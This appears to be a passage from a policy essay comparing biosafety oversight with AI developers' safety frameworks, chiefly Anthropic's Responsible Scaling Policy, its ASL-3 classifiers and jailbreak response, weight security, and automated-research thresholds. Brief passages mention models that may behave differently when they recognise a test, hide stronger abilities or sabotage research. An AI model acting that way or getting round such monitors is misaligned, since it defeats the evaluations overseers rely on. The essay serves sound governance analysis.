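Another weakness is that the people who want the grant are the first to judge the project. Under the 2026 policy, these are the lead scientist and a panel at the same institution. Panel members must not have a conflict of interest in the research they review, but their employer still benefits if the project goes ahead. GAO says overseers should be structurally separate from those they oversee and open about what they do. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* quotes GAO's complaint that little was known about who sat on the department's review group.

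The 2026 policy addresses some of these problems. A single body serves the whole government. It reports every year on its recommendations and must publish its members' names. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists say their work raises no concern. The audits matter because a scientist who underestimates or hides the danger never asks for a review.

The largest gap is privately funded research. In 2022, critics of an experiment at Boston University asked why it had not gone through federal review. University officials answered that the government had not funded it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Epstein points out that the 2024 policy had the same limit as earlier policies, and that closing the gap would take new regulations under existing law or a new statute. The 2026 policy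 narrows the gap a little by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science money to report their privately funded gain-of-function work annually. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar procedures, with a warning that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. The draft biosafety policy in NIH (2026) would keep the same limit.

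A company that wanted to repeat the ferret experiment with its own money would still have to register to possess the virus, because the Select Agent Program applies to everyone. But none of the measures in the table would require the company to show that the experiment was worth the risk.

### What oversight costs

Scientists who oppose these restrictions argue that the research prevents disease. According to GAO, research that enhances pathogens has helped produce influenza vaccines. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that infectious disease experts share the American Society for Microbiology's worry that the 2026 policy could leave people less prepared for an outbreak.

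The best evidence for this complaint is the list of projects the government stopped. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 projects suspended in 2025 and still on hold after the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens also stopped. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Gronvall was guessing at the motive, but tuberculosis is very different from the pandemic flu viruses that started the dispute.

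Even a rule with a clear purpose can hinder the response to an emergency. Officials told GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus to the Select Agent list would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with reports and inspections just when they were busiest. The law allowed the department to waive these requirements for no more than 60 days. The government therefore had to choose between slowing the pandemic response and leaving research on the virus without the programme's controls.

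The restrictions may still have been justified despite these losses, because a single escaped pandemic virus could kill more people than many suspended projects would have saved. But nobody can observe the treatments that a cancelled project would have produced, or the outbreak that a cancelled experiment would have caused. Researchers had tested recombinant bacteria on mice, but nobody can safely test how far an altered flu virus would spread among people, so the two sides have had much less evidence to help them agree.

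### The gene-edited babies

The dispute over human embryos began with CRISPR, a technique published in 2012 that made it cheap and fairly easy to cut DNA at a chosen place. Doctors can use it to treat a patient without affecting anyone else. But heritable editing changes an embryo, sperm or egg, so the descendants of the person who develops from it may inherit any mistake.

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, who had helped to organise the 1975 Asilomar conference. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable gene editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that a given use was appropriate, but that laboratory research could continue. Like the biologists' earlier work, their statement distinguished between acceptable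 and unacceptable experiments. However, no funder made it a worldwide condition of grants, and the organisers named nobody who could decide when society had agreed.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had reliable ways to prevent him from passing it to a child, so the girls faced the risks of editing for very little medical benefit. A third edited child was born later.

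China's health ministry had barred the procedure in 2003, but its rules carried no criminal penalty. Investigators later found that He Jiankui had forged ethics approval documents. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had spoken out publicly. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

The university dismissed He in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China had no criminal law against editing embryos for reproduction, so the court had to rely on a general law about medical practice. China made it a crime in 2021.

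The 2015 statement gave scientists an agreed standard by which to condemn He within hours, and his secrecy suggests that he knew how they would react. When a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry answered that it would be premature. But scientists condemned He only after the children were born. Such a norm works mainly on people who value their colleagues' approval more than what they hope to gain by breaking it, and He seems to have expected fame. In 1974 one defector would probably have done no harm, because the organisms were mostly safe, but one scientist editing embryos was enough to produce the result that the norm was meant to prevent.

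Scientists and international bodies then tried to strengthen the norm. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, asked governments to pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave notice and consulted its public. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended better registration of experiments and a way for people to report suspected violations, which might have helped the scientists who knew about He. But neither group could compel a country to take part. A third summit concluded in 2023 that heritable editing remained unacceptable for now, and in 2025 three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

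National law went further. Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that heritable editing is illegal in most countries. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending bills since late 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. Even privately funded trials need the agency's permission, so the restriction covers the private firms that the gain-of-function policies miss.

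### Back at Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents, including scientists, artists, activists and Indigenous representatives, met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Clark (2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by explaining that some people remember the 1975 conference as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape regulation.

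The meeting did not choose between these accounts. It led to 27 separate "entreaties", each endorsed by at least 10 percent of the participants, whereas the 1975 conference had ended with a vote on one set of recommendations. The AI researchers who met there in 2017 had required 90 percent support. The low threshold let people make detailed proposals on biological weapons or the release of engineered organisms, but governments could not tell what the participants as a whole wanted.

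Several participants thought the 1975 approach had suited its time but not the present. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that bringing the experts together had been right when very few people did the work. He no longer thought researchers alone should decide, and he found it hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding again because the tools are now cheap and widespread. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) carried an open statement in which critics outside the meeting went further, challenging the democratic legitimacy of any policy the participants might propose.

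Cobb, a biologist and historian who took part in the anniversary meeting, drew much the same lesson as Collingridge, that people should debate a technology before large financial interests depend on it. A few weeks before the 1975 conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had already secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb believes that if this had come out, people would have seen the scientists' rules as a way of getting rich. Gain-of-function research and human gene editing had tested the 1975 approach most severely, but Cobb noticed that participants at the anniversary meeting hardly discussed the first, although the organisers had raised it, and did not debate the second at all.

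Some participants wanted to extend biosafety levels to new hazards. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes proposals for graded precautions for releasing engineered organisms into soil or water, and for graded access to the data that train biological AI models. One reason for wanting data controls was Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and writes genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of its publication a user had added such data back and shared the resulting model online. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed five grades of data control in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). Most biological data would stay open, while researchers would use the most dangerous kinds inside secure computer systems. They admit that the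 grades assume a model learns dangerous skills mainly from closely related data, and that this assumption needs more testing.

The meeting's most encouraging example was mirror life. Nobody can make a mirror microbe yet, but the immune system might not recognise one, and in December 2024 dozens of scientists, including some who had hoped to build one, warned against trying. Nineteen months later the U.S. government barred federal funding for such work. Scientists still disagree about whether a ban is right at this stage, and private laboratories can still try. Even so, biologists asked for restraint while the dangerous experiment was still years away, which the participants of 1975 had not done.

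### What a copy of the model would need

Anyone who copies this system has to decide when in a project the review happens. The advisory board in 2011 could argue only about publication because no one had been required to weigh the pandemic risk before the work began. An AI company that first examines a model just before releasing it would have a similar problem, since by then the model exists and someone could steal it.

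The rule also has to apply to anyone who does the dangerous work, regardless of who funds it. American officials knew that their rules didn't cover privately funded research, but never closed that gap in more than a decade of revisions. Governments have had more success regulating people who already needed permission for something else, such as practising medicine or testing a treatment on patients. Regulating private AI developers would require a similar form of permission, either a licence they already depend on or a new one that a legislature creates.

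A pause needs an end condition that someone can meet by a given date. None of the three halts to gain-of-function research had one that worked, and each lasted at least a year. These cases are good evidence for the fear that a temporary halt in AI research would drag on, although none of the three was meant to be permanent and the first two ended.

The way NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules may be the hardest part of the biological model to copy. NIH could relax them because researchers found safe ways to measure the danger. For pandemic flu, they found none, and the rules moved from voluntary restraint to review to prohibition. Scientists were still arguing about the size of the risk fifteen years after the ferret experiments.

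## AI developers copy parts of biosafety practice, 2019 to 2026

AI developers who worried about their own systems had few rules to follow, so some borrowed from biosafety practice. OpenAI held back a model it thought people might misuse, Stanford University required researchers to describe their projects' risks before it funded them, and Anthropic set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. No law required these measures. Anthropic went furthest by also promising to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

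### GPT-2 and restraint in publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several plausible paragraphs. AI researchers usually published such models in full, but OpenAI published only a small version with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that developers adjust during training). It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text.

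When OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, it noted that people in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated how to publish work that others could misuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it might be wrong. The U.S. biosecurity board had at first recommended similar limits on the bird flu papers of 2011, asking that they leave out details others could use to repeat the experiments.

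OpenAI released a larger version in May, another in August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. Between releases it looked for misuse, found no strong evidence of it, and worked with outside researchers on ways to detect machine-written text. It hoped other developers would also consider releasing models in stages.

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Some complained that it was getting publicity from a model that academics could not examine. GPT-2 was also hard to keep secret. In August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

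The lack of misuse is as hard to interpret as the lack of accidents under the recombinant DNA rules. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or there may have been little to prepare for. But releasing the model in stages had a clear advantage, because OpenAI could see how people used a weak version before releasing a stronger one that it couldn't recall once people had downloaded it.

### Stanford reviews AI projects before funding them

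University ethics boards usually ask whether a study might harm its participants, and seldom consider how it might affect everyone else if it succeeds. In 2020 Stanford started an Ethics and Society Review to consider these wider effects of AI research. Applicants for grants from the university's AI institute had to write a statement on how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of professors from several disciplines read the statements and discussed some of them with the researchers. The institute paid a team only after the team had completed the review.

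The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year and sent back ten of the 35 smaller ones for discussion. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped create the review, and his colleagues then surveyed the researchers. Everyone who answered was willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project.

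The Stanford review was close to what Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed in 2013, and like NIH it got its power from controlling grant money. The survey is some evidence against the complaint that review is a burden, since the researchers did not seem to resent it. But the survey was small and measured what researchers thought of the process, not whether it prevented any harm. The review also covered only applicants for one university's grants, which the companies building frontier models did not need.

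### How the AI Safety Levels worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was meant for dangers that did not exist yet, since language models at the time could do little except chat. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as if-then commitments, under which the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of certain dangerous things.

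Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and the 2023 version of its policy sorted models into these levels. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's restrictions.

| Level | Models it covered | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Those with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None in particular |
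| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more useful to an attacker than a search engine | Rules for users, tests for dangerous abilities and basic protection against theft |
| ASL-3 | Those that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on their own to a limited degree | Strong protection of the weights, and no release if expert testers could get seriously dangerous help |
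| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

In practice the policy worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic named a capability threshold, meaning a dangerous ability that would call for the next level of safeguards.
2. It tested for that ability at regular intervals. In 2023 this meant every three months, or sooner if "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.
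3. It tried to leave a margin, so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute.
4. If a model was about to cross the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release.

This design answers two of the "too early" objections fairly well. People who think the danger is remote lose little by accepting a rule that requires only some testing until the danger appears. And a company that knows too little to write rules for very advanced models can leave those rules blank, as Anthropic did with ASL-4. But both answers depend on the tests, because if the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company never adds the safeguards.

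Testing proved difficult from the start. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways it had not fully followed its own policy. One round of tests was three days late. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict it confidently. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

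Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. It extended the interval between tests to six months because the old schedule had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It dropped the list of prescribed tests and asked its staff to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level first considered, did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. The term "ASL" now referred only to safeguards and no longer to models. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building a model at the level below.

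Most of Anthropic's early changes had sensible reasons, and NIH also kept revising its guidelines. But NIH was relaxing rules for other people's laboratories, while Anthropic was revising rules for itself.

### Claude Opus 4 reaches ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide which safeguards its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed. The main question was whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it could, it would need ASL-3 safeguards.

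In one of Anthropic's tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people who could use only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while plans by those who could also use Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. Both averages had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been well below two or well above three. The test also covered only written plans, not the practical skills needed to make a weapon.

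Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from that spring allowed it to release a model that had crossed the threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment confirmed that the model did not need anything stronger. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards and released it on 22 May.

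There were two sets of ASL-3 safeguards. One was meant to stop the public from getting help with weapons, and Anthropic had outlined the plan for it in October 2024. Suppose that someone asks the model how to grow a dangerous bacterium:

- **Access controls** determine whether the person is an ordinary user or a vetted one, such as a researcher who has a good reason to ask.
- **Classifiers**, separate AI systems trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, check the question and then the answer as the model writes it. They can stop the answer partway through.
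- **Later monitoring** looks for anything the classifiers missed. A cheap model can scan a large number of conversations and pass the suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- **A rapid response** follows if someone finds a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic then retrains the classifiers to catch it.

The other set was meant to stop people from stealing the weights. Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its network. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

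Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed this security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only certain insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the explanation from the time. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted access, that a jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable, but a biologist who wanted to drop a precaution a week before an experiment would have had to persuade a committee that included outsiders.

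The safeguards did not always work as intended. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. A comparable failure in a laboratory would be an air filter that had stopped working for most of a year before anyone noticed.

### Version 3.0 drops the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until then, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 drops this language. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding measures into the second group.

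Anthropic now uses the term AI Safety Level (ASL) only for protections that already exist. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons or replace them with something at least as strong. But it never defined ASL-4 in detail and no longer plans to, because it now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". For models past a threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become much more likely, and leaves them to decide how to achieve this. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ widely on what counts as a strong argument.

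Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish two kinds of documents. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, has to explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, because answering questions about biology is easier than making a weapon. Anthropic had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials took so long that more powerful models were available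 by the time they finished.

This ambiguity mattered because Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and it was hard to persuade them while Anthropic was unsure whether its own model was dangerous. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness.

The other reason was that one company could not take some of the measures alone. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. It considers the highest, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and it could no longer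 do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

This argument is a version of the objection that rules do more harm than good, and it applies better to AI than to recombinant DNA. In 1974 the leading laboratories all paused together, so none gained much from the others' waiting. But the argument is also very convenient for Anthropic, because it supports what a company with investors and customers would want to do anyway. It depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and on its presence at the frontier making them more careful rather than just faster. Outsiders cannot easily check either condition.

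### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the latest, still has some commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The strictest apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those crossing its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
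| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of them promises a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. People most fear a race in that situation, and Anthropic gave it as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such a case.

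A laboratory that handles Ebola virus needs biosafety level 4 precautions even if a rival laboratory abroad does without them. However, a virologist who stops work does not usually make other laboratories more dangerous, whereas Anthropic thinks that if it stopped, AI development elsewhere could become more dangerous.

### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund assessed the rewrite for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first they disliked it, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the required safeguards would have publicly embarrassed Anthropic and might have attracted regulators. A pause would also have been a believable signal that the danger was serious, because it would have been costly. They doubted that a report admitting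 to high risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

However, the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version broadened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting this impression.

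Williams and Freund came to see the new version more favourably by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they had thought unlikely even before the change. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the risk. Or it could admit that it would probably not pause and publish more about its risks instead. They thought the third option was best, and particularly liked that the Risk Reports cover some models the company uses only internally.

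The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to look too hard for danger. If the company announced that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have needed very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so it stood to gain from deciding that the evidence was unclear. Biologists have the same incentive when they decide whether their own work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. The new policy reduces the temptation by reducing the consequences. This is not clearly an improvement, because ending fines for pollution would probably also make factories report it more honestly, but would give them less reason to prevent it.

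Williams and Freund also worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by then might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own. They thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if the real problem was that one company could not act alone. They also objected that Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to leave out of its reports. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, and the evidence that it had done so was its own comparison.

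### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The most difficult revisions concerned the threshold for automating AI research, which is Anthropic's attempt to define when recursive self-improvement begins. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as the newest.

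Earlier versions of the policy had a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the change did not let it avoid the subject. But people write rules in advance for moments like this, and Anthropic removed the rule when the judgement was getting harder.

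A company meets the remaining threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that the doubling is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company would meet the test by achieving that gain in one year. Researchers who work twice as fast may not achieve this, because they may have to wait for computers. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down by as much.

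This is much harder to check than whether a laboratory contains the tuberculosis bacterium, because people can only estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to check Anthropic's estimates. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

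In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how close they were: METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

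On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

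A company that uses forecasts can act earlier than one that waits for benchmarks, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and the filing does not identify the future models or include a prediction of how fast progress will be.

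Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and central records of all critical AI development. Under the plan, AI systems search these records for signs of sabotage by people or other AI systems. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves out important information. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) quotes another part of the filing, where Anthropic said it was considering a further revision to keep people in charge of developing frontier models. That same month, Amodei argued for pacing the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

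In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had in effect predicted that thresholds would work more like prompts for judgement than like rules. He expected any leading company to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model was obviously dangerous but technically had not crossed it. He would prefer companies to keep to their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. Anthropic's decision in November doesn't quite fit either prediction, because the company declared the threshold met earlier than the evidence from current models required. But Anthropic had already made sure that this would not force it to pause.

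### Where the comparison with biosafety fails

A biologist can look up how dangerous tuberculosis is before working with it, because the bacterium has been killing people for thousands of years and doctors know how it spreads. An AI developer has to build a model before finding out what it can do, and by then its weights can be stolen. Testing during training helps only if dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for the tests to catch them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes as models grow among the limits of its assessment.

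The tests are also better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. A model that helps a novice plan a weapon clearly has that ability, but a model that fails to help may have been asked in the wrong way. This may have happened in 2024, when the testers left out step-by-step reasoning. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, a problem biologists don't have with bacteria, though bacteria can surprise them in other ways. Anthropic lists this problem among the limits of its assessment, along with the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

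Tests can also fail once models pass nearly every question, because they can no longer distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. According to ai.rud.is, this had happened by August 2026 to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research. Laboratories do not have this problem with Ebola virus, because its danger changes little from year to year.

The AI Safety Levels deal with uncertain risks, so they resemble past work on new organisms more than they resemble the modern biosafety levels, which mostly deal with known germs. NIH had to guess at the risks when it wrote its 1976 guidelines, and the virologists who altered bird flu did not know how well it would spread between ferrets until they tested it. But reassuring tests helped NIH relax its rules, whereas Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause partly because it could not measure the danger well enough.

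Containing an organism, which is all biosafety levels have to do, is also an easier task. Protecting model weights is reasonably similar to physical containment. But Anthropic also sells access to its models, so its safeguards have to separate harmful uses from useful ones among a great many customers. Biosafety levels include no comparable procedure for giving a pathogen to the public and monitoring what each person does with it.

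Finally, biologists do not write their own biosafety levels or approve their own riskier experiments, whereas Anthropic wrote the AI Safety Levels, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. It has now revised the policy eight times. Outside review has improved, since METR has read private reports and published its disagreements, but METR is not entirely free to explain them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster.

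## A call for a moratorium, and the objection that AI law was too early, 2023 to 2025

Six months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, thousands of people asked every AI developer to pause training of more powerful models. No leading developer did. California's legislature then tried to make some precautions compulsory. This gave people who thought rules were premature a specific bill to argue about, after they had mostly argued about machines that nobody had built.

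### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable language model than any rival's, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to pause.

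The request did not cover most AI work. Companies could keep selling GPT-4, and universities could keep training smaller models. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit the protocols. Policymakers would meanwhile speed up their work on AI regulators, liability and the tracking of large pools of computing power.

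Part of the disagreement was about timing. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

They also appealed to biology in a footnote listing four things that society had supposedly paused: human cloning, heritable gene editing, gain-of-function research and eugenics. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added the 1975 Asilomar conference. Most of these precedents are weak. The American pause on funding gain-of-function research had ended more than five years earlier, and He Jiankui had already broken the norm against heritable editing. Eugenics was a policy that governments abandoned after it had done great harm. The Asilomar conference is a better example, although its participants met to end a moratorium.

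By early May more than 27,000 people had signed. They included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Roman Yampolskiy, who had proposed review boards for AI research a decade earlier, also signed, as did Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. The prominent signatories included a few Google DeepMind researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

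The institute believed that the companies wanted a pause but could not risk stopping alone, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) writes that the proposal was "promptly ignored", even by many of its authors and signatories. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

In May 2023 the heads of all three companies did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no call to stop any work. One of the signers was Demis Hassabis, who had once said it was much too early to think about regulation.

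### How the request differed from the one in 1974

| | Letter of July 1974 | Letter of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Eleven scientists on a National Academy of Sciences committee, including leaders in the technique | A charity's staff, advised by AI experts and the heads of several AI nonprofits |
| What would stop | Two listed types of experiment | Training anything "more powerful" than GPT-4 |
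| Who could enforce it | Nobody, though NIH paid for most of the research | Nobody, unless governments stepped in |
| What the time was for | An international meeting, studies of the hazards, and guidelines | Shared safety protocols and faster work on regulation |
| When it would end | When scientists had evaluated the hazards or could contain them | After six months or more |

In 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked other scientists to join its signatories in putting off experiments, some of which the signatories might have done themselves. Most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop. This difference probably matters more than how popular the request was, because the 1974 letter was not universally popular either. The National Library of Medicine records that many scientists protested but complied.

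The 2023 request affected only a few companies, but it was vague. AI developers could not be sure what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, whereas biologists in 1974 could tell whether an experiment involved DNA from an animal virus. The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4.

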